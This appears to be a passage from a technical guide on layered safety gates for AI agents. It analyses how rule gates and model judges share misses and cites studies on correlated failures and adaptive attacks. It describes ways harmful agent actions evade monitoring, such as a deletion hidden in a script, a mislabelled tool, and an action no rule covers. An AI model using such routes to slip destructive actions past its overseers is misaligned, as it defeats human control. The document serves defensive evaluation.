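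Suppose a rule gate and a model judge each miss 9.8% of bad actions, as in the earlier example, but find different ones hard:

| Bad actions | Share | Rule gate misses | Judge misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 80% | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard for the rule gate | 10% | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Hard for the judge | 10% | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| All | 100% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 0.35% |

The joint miss rate of 0.35% is well below 0.96%, the product of the two gates' individual miss rates. But if only 2% of the actions move from the easy group to a new group that is hard for both gates, the joint miss rate rises to 1.6%, above the new product of 1.3%.

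A less accurate gate can be the better one to add. In the earlier example, adding a second gate of the same kind left a joint miss rate of 6.4%. Adding a gate that misses 20% of bad actions, easy and hard alike, would leave 2%, although on its own it misses twice as many as the other second gate. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software methods, where two that are worse individually can form a better pair.

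Developers seldom know the patterns of difficulty in advance. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of real data, it was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. So using different methods will probably help, but a company can't assume that they cancel out each other's weaknesses.

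Testing can confirm a joint miss rate only when the target is fairly modest. To be 99% confident that two gates jointly miss fewer than one bad action in a thousand, a company needs to run about 4,600 representative bad actions without a joint miss. Showing that each gate alone misses less than about 3.2% takes only some 140 bad actions without a miss, and multiplying the two rates gives the same one in a thousand. The smaller test is probably part of the appeal of multiplying, but the result depends on assuming that the gates miss independently, which the test doesn't show. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify that assumption at the extreme reliability life-critical software requires.

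### When every gate reads the same text

The simplest reason that agent gates in particular fail together is that they often check the same text. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), every guardrail receives the agent's current plan, the proposed call and its arguments. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes a common arrangement in which rules search the action's text for patterns and judges read that text too.

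Suppose a coding agent has written a script called cleanup.sh that deletes customer files, and now proposes the command "bash cleanup.sh". The rule gate searches the command for "rm -rf" and doesn't find it. To the judge, the command looks like routine tidying. The two gates have different code and work in different ways, but both miss the deletion because it doesn't appear in the text they receive.

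The remedy is to give at least one gate facts from a different source. Tether gets them from its disposable copy of the file system, and the airline's cancellation gate gets them from the booking record.

But a company can't test a payment or an email in a disposable copy. A second record is useful only if the person who wrote the misleading text can't also edit that record. And some facts, such as whether a customer agreed to a change, may exist only in the conversation.

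### When every gate uses one wrong label

One wrong label can defeat a whole registry, just as it defeats both of KAIJU's ceilings. Suppose the author of a tool named "archive_account" labels it reversible, but the system permanently erases archived accounts after 30 days. The authorization gate requires a manager's approval only for irreversible actions, so it allows the call. The risk gate allows it because of the label, and so does a judge that receives the label in the tool's description. The registry records three approvals that all depend on the author's mistake.

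Zhang proposes that every guarantee about an agent's output name the components it relies on and the assumptions it makes. A company could keep such a list for each gate. Any item that appears on every list can make every gate fail at once, so it deserves a second check. For example, someone other than a tool's author could run the tool on a test account and record what changed.

This catches only the dependencies that someone wrote down. Gates may all rely on the same login service or clock without anyone noticing. The check on the label can also miss problems, because a test that lasts an afternoon won't reveal an erasure that happens after 30 days.

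### When no gate has a rule for the action

Suppose a company has five good gates for refunds and then gives its support agent a tool for issuing gift cards. None of the gates has a rule about gift cards, so all five abstain and the action runs by default. The joint miss rate for fraudulent gift cards is 100%, and adding a sixth refund gate wouldn't change it.

If 5% of bad actions fall outside every gate's rules and the default lets them run, the gates together will miss at least 5% of bad actions, no matter how many gates there are or how well they catch the other 95%.

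Denying by default removes the floor, but it can also block legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that stops any call whose effect it can't model, such as a general shell command. On one benchmark, such tools accounted for 13% of the calls it stopped. Coding agents do much of their legitimate work through shell commands, so a company that adopts this policy has to model more tools or put up with the interruptions. If the policy fails, it will probably be because someone tires of the interruptions and adds a rule that allows all shell commands, including those the guard can't model.

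### When judges share a model or its training

A company might use the same model, with different instructions, for two judges, one checking scope and the other risk. Suppose an agent proposes to change a folder's sharing setting so that anyone with the link can open it, and the model misinterprets the new setting as limiting access to colleagues. Both judges will probably allow the change. If the agent also runs on that model, the same mistake may lead it to propose the change and the judges to allow it.

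*StepGuard* (2026) classifies the 268 unsafe cases that a trained guard model missed in tests. In 47, the model misunderstood what a tool did or failed to recognise malicious use of it. Another 47 were violations of authorization or privacy. Rewording the instructions may not correct a misunderstanding of what a tool does.

Dung and Mai find a similar pattern in methods for training AI systems to behave as their developers intend. They compared seven methods with seven conditions under which a method might fail, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities. Three of the methods train a model on human feedback, feedback from another AI, and the judgments of a weaker supervisor, respectively. Training on human feedback can fail under five of the seven conditions, and the other two methods can fail under those same five and one more. The three overlap partly because they fit into the same standard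 training process and rely on the assumption that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.

A more promising pair was debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which directly alters a model's internal activity. The only condition Dung and Mai identify as clearly threatening both is that the model may generalise dangerously from its training. Because these are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, they don't yield a correlation. But a registry's designers could use the same method, listing the conditions under which each gate could fail and looking for any that appear in every list.

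Using judges from different developers may help somewhat, but their models learn from overlapping material, and in the experiment by Ron and colleagues such models often made the same geometric mistake. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* also found that two judges gave much less protection than two independent gates would. Pairing a judge with a rule gate changes the method as well as the model, which is closer to what Littlewood and Miller had in mind. This works only where someone can write the condition down, so judges alone may still have to check requirements that depend on a conversation.

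### When each gate's owner relies on the others

People build a gate differently when they know other gates exist. The finance team may set a generous refund limit because it expects the scope check to catch refunds on the wrong order. The author of the scope check may compare only the customer's name, assuming that the payment service verifies the order. A manager who receives the escalated call may approve it because two automatic gates have already allowed it. Each decision is reasonable if the other checks work as expected, but nobody has checked the order number.

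According to Knight and Leveson, some engineers argued that each version in N-version programming could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting among the versions would make up the difference. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. Believing that gates fail independently can therefore do additional harm, because it gives people a reason to make each gate less reliable.

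The remedy is to make one gate responsible for each kind of harm and to test that gate with the others switched off. To test for wrong-order refunds, the company would propose the refund on order 4417 and require the scope check to deny it. Zhang adds that the responsible component must be able to do the job. A scope check that can't read the ticket shouldn't be responsible for matching refunds to tickets.

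A list of harms includes only those its writers thought of. Naming one gate as responsible for a harm may also make the owners of the other gates even less careful. For irreversible harms, it's safer to require two gates with different information to pass the test separately. Passing the known cases still doesn't show how often both gates miss the same unfamiliar one. To find that out, the company has to run both gates on a fresh set of bad actions and count how many get past both.

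## How far the misses of real gates overlap

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang ran five gates on the same set of agents' actions and counted their shared misses. The rule gate shared few misses with the model judges, but the judges shared many with one another.

### One rule gate and four judges

Yang used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as destructive commands and commands that expose passwords. Of these, 560 are labeled as actions to block and 379 as actions to allow. The other 180 are labeled as needing only a warning and are left out of the counts. The rule gate has 174 rules that each search the action's text for a pattern. The four judges are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Every gate can return allow, warn, block or "review", which escalates the action to a person.

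Each action came with a written description, which Yang hid from the judges because it often revealed whether the action was bad. On one set of actions, a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, missed five bad actions without the descriptions and none with them. A company that tests its gates on examples with such descriptions could therefore underestimate how many bad actions the gates will miss.

| Pair of gates | Each alone misses | Product | Both miss |
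|---|---|---|---|
| Rule gate and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The rule gate and Opus shared about as many misses as multiplying their separate miss rates predicts, while Haiku and Opus shared nearly five times as many. Adding Haiku to Opus halves the misses, but adding the rule gate instead removes almost nine-tenths of them, even though the rule gate is less accurate than Haiku on its own.

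These figures count a review verdict as stopping the action. Yang also reports a strict count, which counts a review verdict as a miss because nothing has stopped the action yet. The figures below use the strict count unless otherwise noted.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that two gates fail independently, because a small sample can hide a real association. Yang therefore tested whether the data could rule out any association strong enough to double or halve the odds of a miss. The data couldn't rule this out for any of the four pairs of the rule gate and a judge. For the rule gate and GPT-5.5, a miss by one could plausibly have multiplied the odds of a miss by the other by anything from one-third to ten. A looser test passed all four pairs, but it also passed two judges that clearly shared misses, so Yang discarded it. The study found no overlap beyond chance between the rules and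 the judges, but it didn't show that there is none.

### How many independent gates a pair is worth

Yang turns each joint miss rate into a number of independent gates. If *n* independent gates each miss a share *g* of bad actions, they all miss the same action with probability *g*ⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate *J* and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln *J* / ln *g*

Real gates have different miss rates, so *g* is their geometric mean, which for two gates is √(*p*₁*p*₂). Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions when review counts as a stop, and they missed 29 together:

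*n* = ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) = −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.32

The two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. The same calculation gives 2.06 for the rule gate and Opus, slightly more than two because slightly fewer actions got past both than the product of their miss rates predicts.

A pair with complete overlap scores exactly 1 only if both gates have the same miss rate. Suppose one gate misses 5% of bad actions and the other misses 50%, including all of that 5%. The second gate stops nothing that the first misses, so the joint miss rate is 5%. But the geometric mean is 15.8%, and the score is ln 0.05 / ln 0.158 ≈ 1.62. The score is above 1 because the better gate's miss rate is below the geometric mean, so a score above 1 doesn't show that the second gate stops anything new.

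Yang therefore gives the lowest possible score beside each result, along with a rescaled score, *x*, that is 0 for complete overlap and 1 for independence. For two gates, the definition of *x* simplifies to:

joint miss = (better gate's miss rate) × (other gate's miss rate)ˣ

| Gates | Independent gates they are worth | Lowest possible | *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges, six pairs | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 | 0.08–0.33 |
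| Rule gate and one judge, four pairs | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 | 0.86–1.10 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | – |
| Rule gate and four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | – |

The last row is very uncertain because only two actions got past all five gates. The fourth judge was also a poor substitute for rules, since all four judges together failed to stop 19 bad actions, while the rule gate with any single judge failed to stop 7 to 14.

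This pattern was more stable than the accuracy of any one judge. When Yang ran the Claude judges again with fixed model versions, an older Sonnet missed 21 bad actions, while the newer one had missed 95 (counting review as a stop). The older model raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 legitimate actions, compared with four for the newer one. Yet pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 independent gates, and the rule gate paired with one judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18.

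It isn't clear why the judges' misses overlap. Some actions are probably hard for every judge, but Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap this explains range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. Disguised commands got past two judges together less often than plainly written ones, so disguise doesn't appear to explain the overlap.

### Judges from different companies

In Yang's tests, using a second judge from another company made little difference to the overlap. Two Claude judges were worth 1.22 to 1.32 independent gates, and GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge was worth 1.34 to 1.44. Nobody had recorded the exact version or settings of GPT-5.5, so its small advantage may not be real. The DeepSeek judge, which had full records, was worth 1.26 to 1.34 when paired with each of the other four judges.

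Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, help explain why using models from different developers may not be enough to keep gates from missing the same actions. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false statement. In one test, they inferred each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

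The researchers estimated that the correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, so reducing it this much made a difference of about one percentage point. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A company choosing a second judge may gain more from testing several candidates than from picking an unfamiliar brand.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from the first or contradicts it. With an average error correlation of 0.391, a standard formula for correlated votes gives:

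9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

This formula measures how well errors average out in a majority vote, so its result isn't comparable with Yang's. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, a figure more relevant to deny-overrides. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. "Wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators. The annotators sometimes disagreed strongly with each other, so some of the 51 items may have no clear answer.

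Joint failures can also be more common than pairwise correlations would predict. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems with definite answers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model that used every pair's correlation predicted 2.3%. Because the count is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Still, a table of pairwise correlations could make a registry look safer than it is.

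The combining rule determines how much these shared errors matter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only a few models give, whereas under deny-overrides a single judge's denial would be enough to block the action.

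Some panels have less overlap in their errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families unanimously gave a wrong answer on six of 198 science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. But improving the models may not remove the overlap, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors.

It may be possible to choose models whose misses overlap less before testing them on the actual task. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well two models' responses compress together, since texts with a similar structure compress better as one file than separately. Models whose responses shared less structure tended to share fewer wrong answers on unrelated benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. Groups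 of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under a majority vote than other equally capable groups. Nobody has shown that the method works for agents that use tools.

Yang tested only chat models as judges, but other kinds of model may share their mistakes too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The models graded essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. When the first decision model was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, where 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. For the second, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. All the judges may have read the grading scales differently from the human graders, which would count as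 a shared error here. Even so, it would be risky to assume that a judge makes different mistakes because it produces a different kind of output.

### Actions that nobody wrote rules for

The rule gate missed about 6% of the bad actions in two of Yang's three sets of actions. The third set covers areas the default rules weren't written for, such as cloud accounts, databases and software packages, and there the gate missed 46 of 87 bad actions (52.9%). A gate with that miss rate can be little help even if its mistakes are quite unlike a judge's, because it lets through about half of the bad actions the judge misses.

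The rule gate's advantage over a second judge also mostly disappeared on the unfamiliar set. There, the rule gate with a judge beat a pair of judges in only one of 12 comparisons, compared with all 12 on the largest set.

Even the 6% figures make the rules look better than they are, because the project that developed the rule gate also produced all three sets of actions. Its developers tuned the rules on one set. They added rules to cover actions in another set that exposed gaps, and kept those actions in the set. The low joint miss rates for the rules and judges depend heavily on these two sets.

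Yang therefore ran the rule gate and the three Claude judges on another team's collection of risky shell scripts. Of the 558 scripts that every judge assessed, the rules missed 431 and the judges between 336 and 407. The rescaled score *x* was 0.43 to 0.49 for the rule gate with a judge, about halfway between complete overlap and independence, and 0.11 to 0.19 for pairs of judges. The rule gate's misses still overlapped less with the judges' misses than the judges' misses did with one another, but by the formula above, more than half of the scripts got past both the rule gate and a judge.

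Judges lose accuracy on unfamiliar material too. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the safety classifier Llama Guard missed 15% of a curated set of violations but 46% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo. In Wang and Gao's *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026), the language model GLM-5.2 missed 12% of the unsafe agent records in one collection and 69% in another.

### Attackers who adapt

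Nobody changed the actions in Yang's study to get them past the gates, so its joint miss rates don't apply to a fraudster who keeps trying. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested safeguards against an attacker who adapts. Their seven safeguards protect a chatbot from requests for harmful content, not an agent from harmful tool calls, but the distinctions they draw apply to both. They separate three quantities that people easily confuse:

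| Quantity | How to measure it | The same question about refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Which harmful aims an attacker can achieve against both checks | Attack each check separately, with inputs tailored to it. | Can a fraudster get an improper refund past the scope check, and also get one past the risk check, perhaps with a different call? |
| Which inputs defeat both checks | Give both checks the same inputs. | Does the same refund call get past both? |
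| What gets past the assembled stack | Attack all the checks together. | Can the fraudster find any call that gets past the whole registry? |

Yang measured the second quantity. The first can be high while the second is low if both checks have weaknesses but no single call exploits both. Neither the first nor the second determines the third.

For the first quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed found correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between safeguards, leaving out one strong classifier. These correlations don't by themselves show that the safeguards share blind spots, because much of the overlap arose from some kinds of harmful content being easier to get from the chatbot than others, with or without a safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the unprotected chatbot in separate runs, the results of different runs had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded this baseline.

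For the second quantity, two safeguards had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 test inputs at the settings used. Without a comparison run that had no safeguards, that correlation could have looked like a blind spot shared by two working checks.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards together, 57% of the attempts succeeded, more than the 47% predicted from testing each safeguard separately. The prediction counted only the requests that got past every safeguard in those tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to safeguards interfering with one another, but chance variation between the separate tests could explain much of it. An attack on the unprotected chatbot succeeded about 74% of the time. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two such attacks would both succeed on only about 67% of the requests, so this method predicts a benefit from combining safeguards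 even when there are no safeguards.

Adding the strong classifier to the six reduced successful attacks to 2%, but the classifier alone reduced them to 3%. With a different attack method, 19% of attacks got past the classifier alone. A miss rate measured against one attacker may therefore be a poor predictor of the miss rate against another.

The assembled stack also refused more harmless requests than expected from the separate tests. Tested one at a time, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 such requests between them, but together they refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the chatbot answers, so the others run under different conditions than in their separate tests. Gates that rewrite a tool call could cause the same problem. The chatbots in these tests were small models from 2023, so the rates probably don't apply to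 current agents.

### Measuring what a new gate adds

Companies usually compare gates by their individual miss rates, which can be misleading, as Yang's results show. The three Claude judges together missed 26 of the 560 bad actions if review counts as a stop, and 32 if it doesn't. The table shows the effect of adding one more gate to these three.

| Gate added | Its own miss rate (review stops the action) | All gates miss | Its own miss rate (strict) | All gates miss |
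|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26 | – | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4% | 5 | 9.8% | 19 |
| 174 rules | 13.4% | 4 | 13.9% | 4 |
| 174 rules and a cloud rule pack | 10.0% | 4 | 11.1% | 4 |
| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 24 | 85.7% | 30 |

GPT-5.5 has a lower miss rate than the rule gate in both counts, but the rule gate leaves fewer joint misses. The cloud rule pack reduces the rule gate's miss rate by a fifth in the strict count, but the set of gates catches no more bad actions with it. On the unfamiliar actions, all four judges had already caught every bad action that the pack newly caught. In a test of the rule gate alone, the pack would have looked like a clear improvement. The pack could still be useful to a company that has no judges.

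The table also shows why it matters how a company counts escalations. GPT-5.5 returned review on 47 of the 560 bad actions, far more than any other gate. If each of these counts as a stop, GPT-5.5 looks like the best judge by a wide margin and almost as useful an addition as the rules. In the strict count, its miss rate is ordinary, and it leaves 19 joint misses instead of five. Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the counting method, including the apparent benefit of using judges from different companies. Each time, the lenient count favored the judge that escalated most often. The strict count is closer to the truth if nobody reads the escalated calls. If someone does, the true figure lies between the two counts, since even the best-informed volunteers in the study of reviewers approved about a quarter of harmful requests.

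*Claw-Eval* (2026) gives another reason to test a fixed check beside a judge. A judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations that exact checks of the tool-call arguments had found. With the complete logs, it still missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The comparison includes only violations that the combined system of fixed checks caught, so it doesn't show how many those checks missed.

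A company can test a proposed gate as follows:

1. Collect bad actions that nobody has used to write or tune any of the gates, along with ordinary legitimate calls. Include tools that the agents have only recently started to use.
2. Run every existing gate on every action, without stopping at the first denial, and save the verdicts.
3. List the bad actions that get past all the existing gates.
4. Run the new gate on the same actions. Count how many on the list it stops, and how many legitimate calls it newly blocks or escalates.
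5. Do the count twice, once with escalations as stops and once with escalations as misses.
6. Have someone try to get harmful actions past the complete registry, with the new gate switched on.

The test needs more bad actions as the registry improves. If the existing gates together miss 1%, 1,000 bad actions leave only about ten on which to judge the new gate. A gate that catches three of those ten may be no better than one that catches two. With so few misses, it makes sense to read each one and ask which gate had the information to stop it.

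The company should also save the name of the model behind each verdict. Yang requested one version of Opus, but an older version answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was a field naming the model that responded. The older version handled 79% of the bad actions in the unfamiliar set, compared with 32% in one of the familiar sets, so a difference between versions could easily have been mistaken for a difference between kinds of action. A model update can change which actions a registry misses even if nobody at the company has changed a gate, so the company should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

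Between tests, a company can look for some shared errors without labelling any actions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models accept both, they share an error. For a refund, the company could ask each judge separately whether the call belongs to the ticket and whether it falls outside the ticket. The method can't detect consistent errors, such as when both judges wrongly accept that order 4417 belongs to the ticket and reject the opposite statement. In the researchers' tests, contradictions revealed between 5% and 78% of joint errors, so finding none is weak evidence that two judges share no misses.
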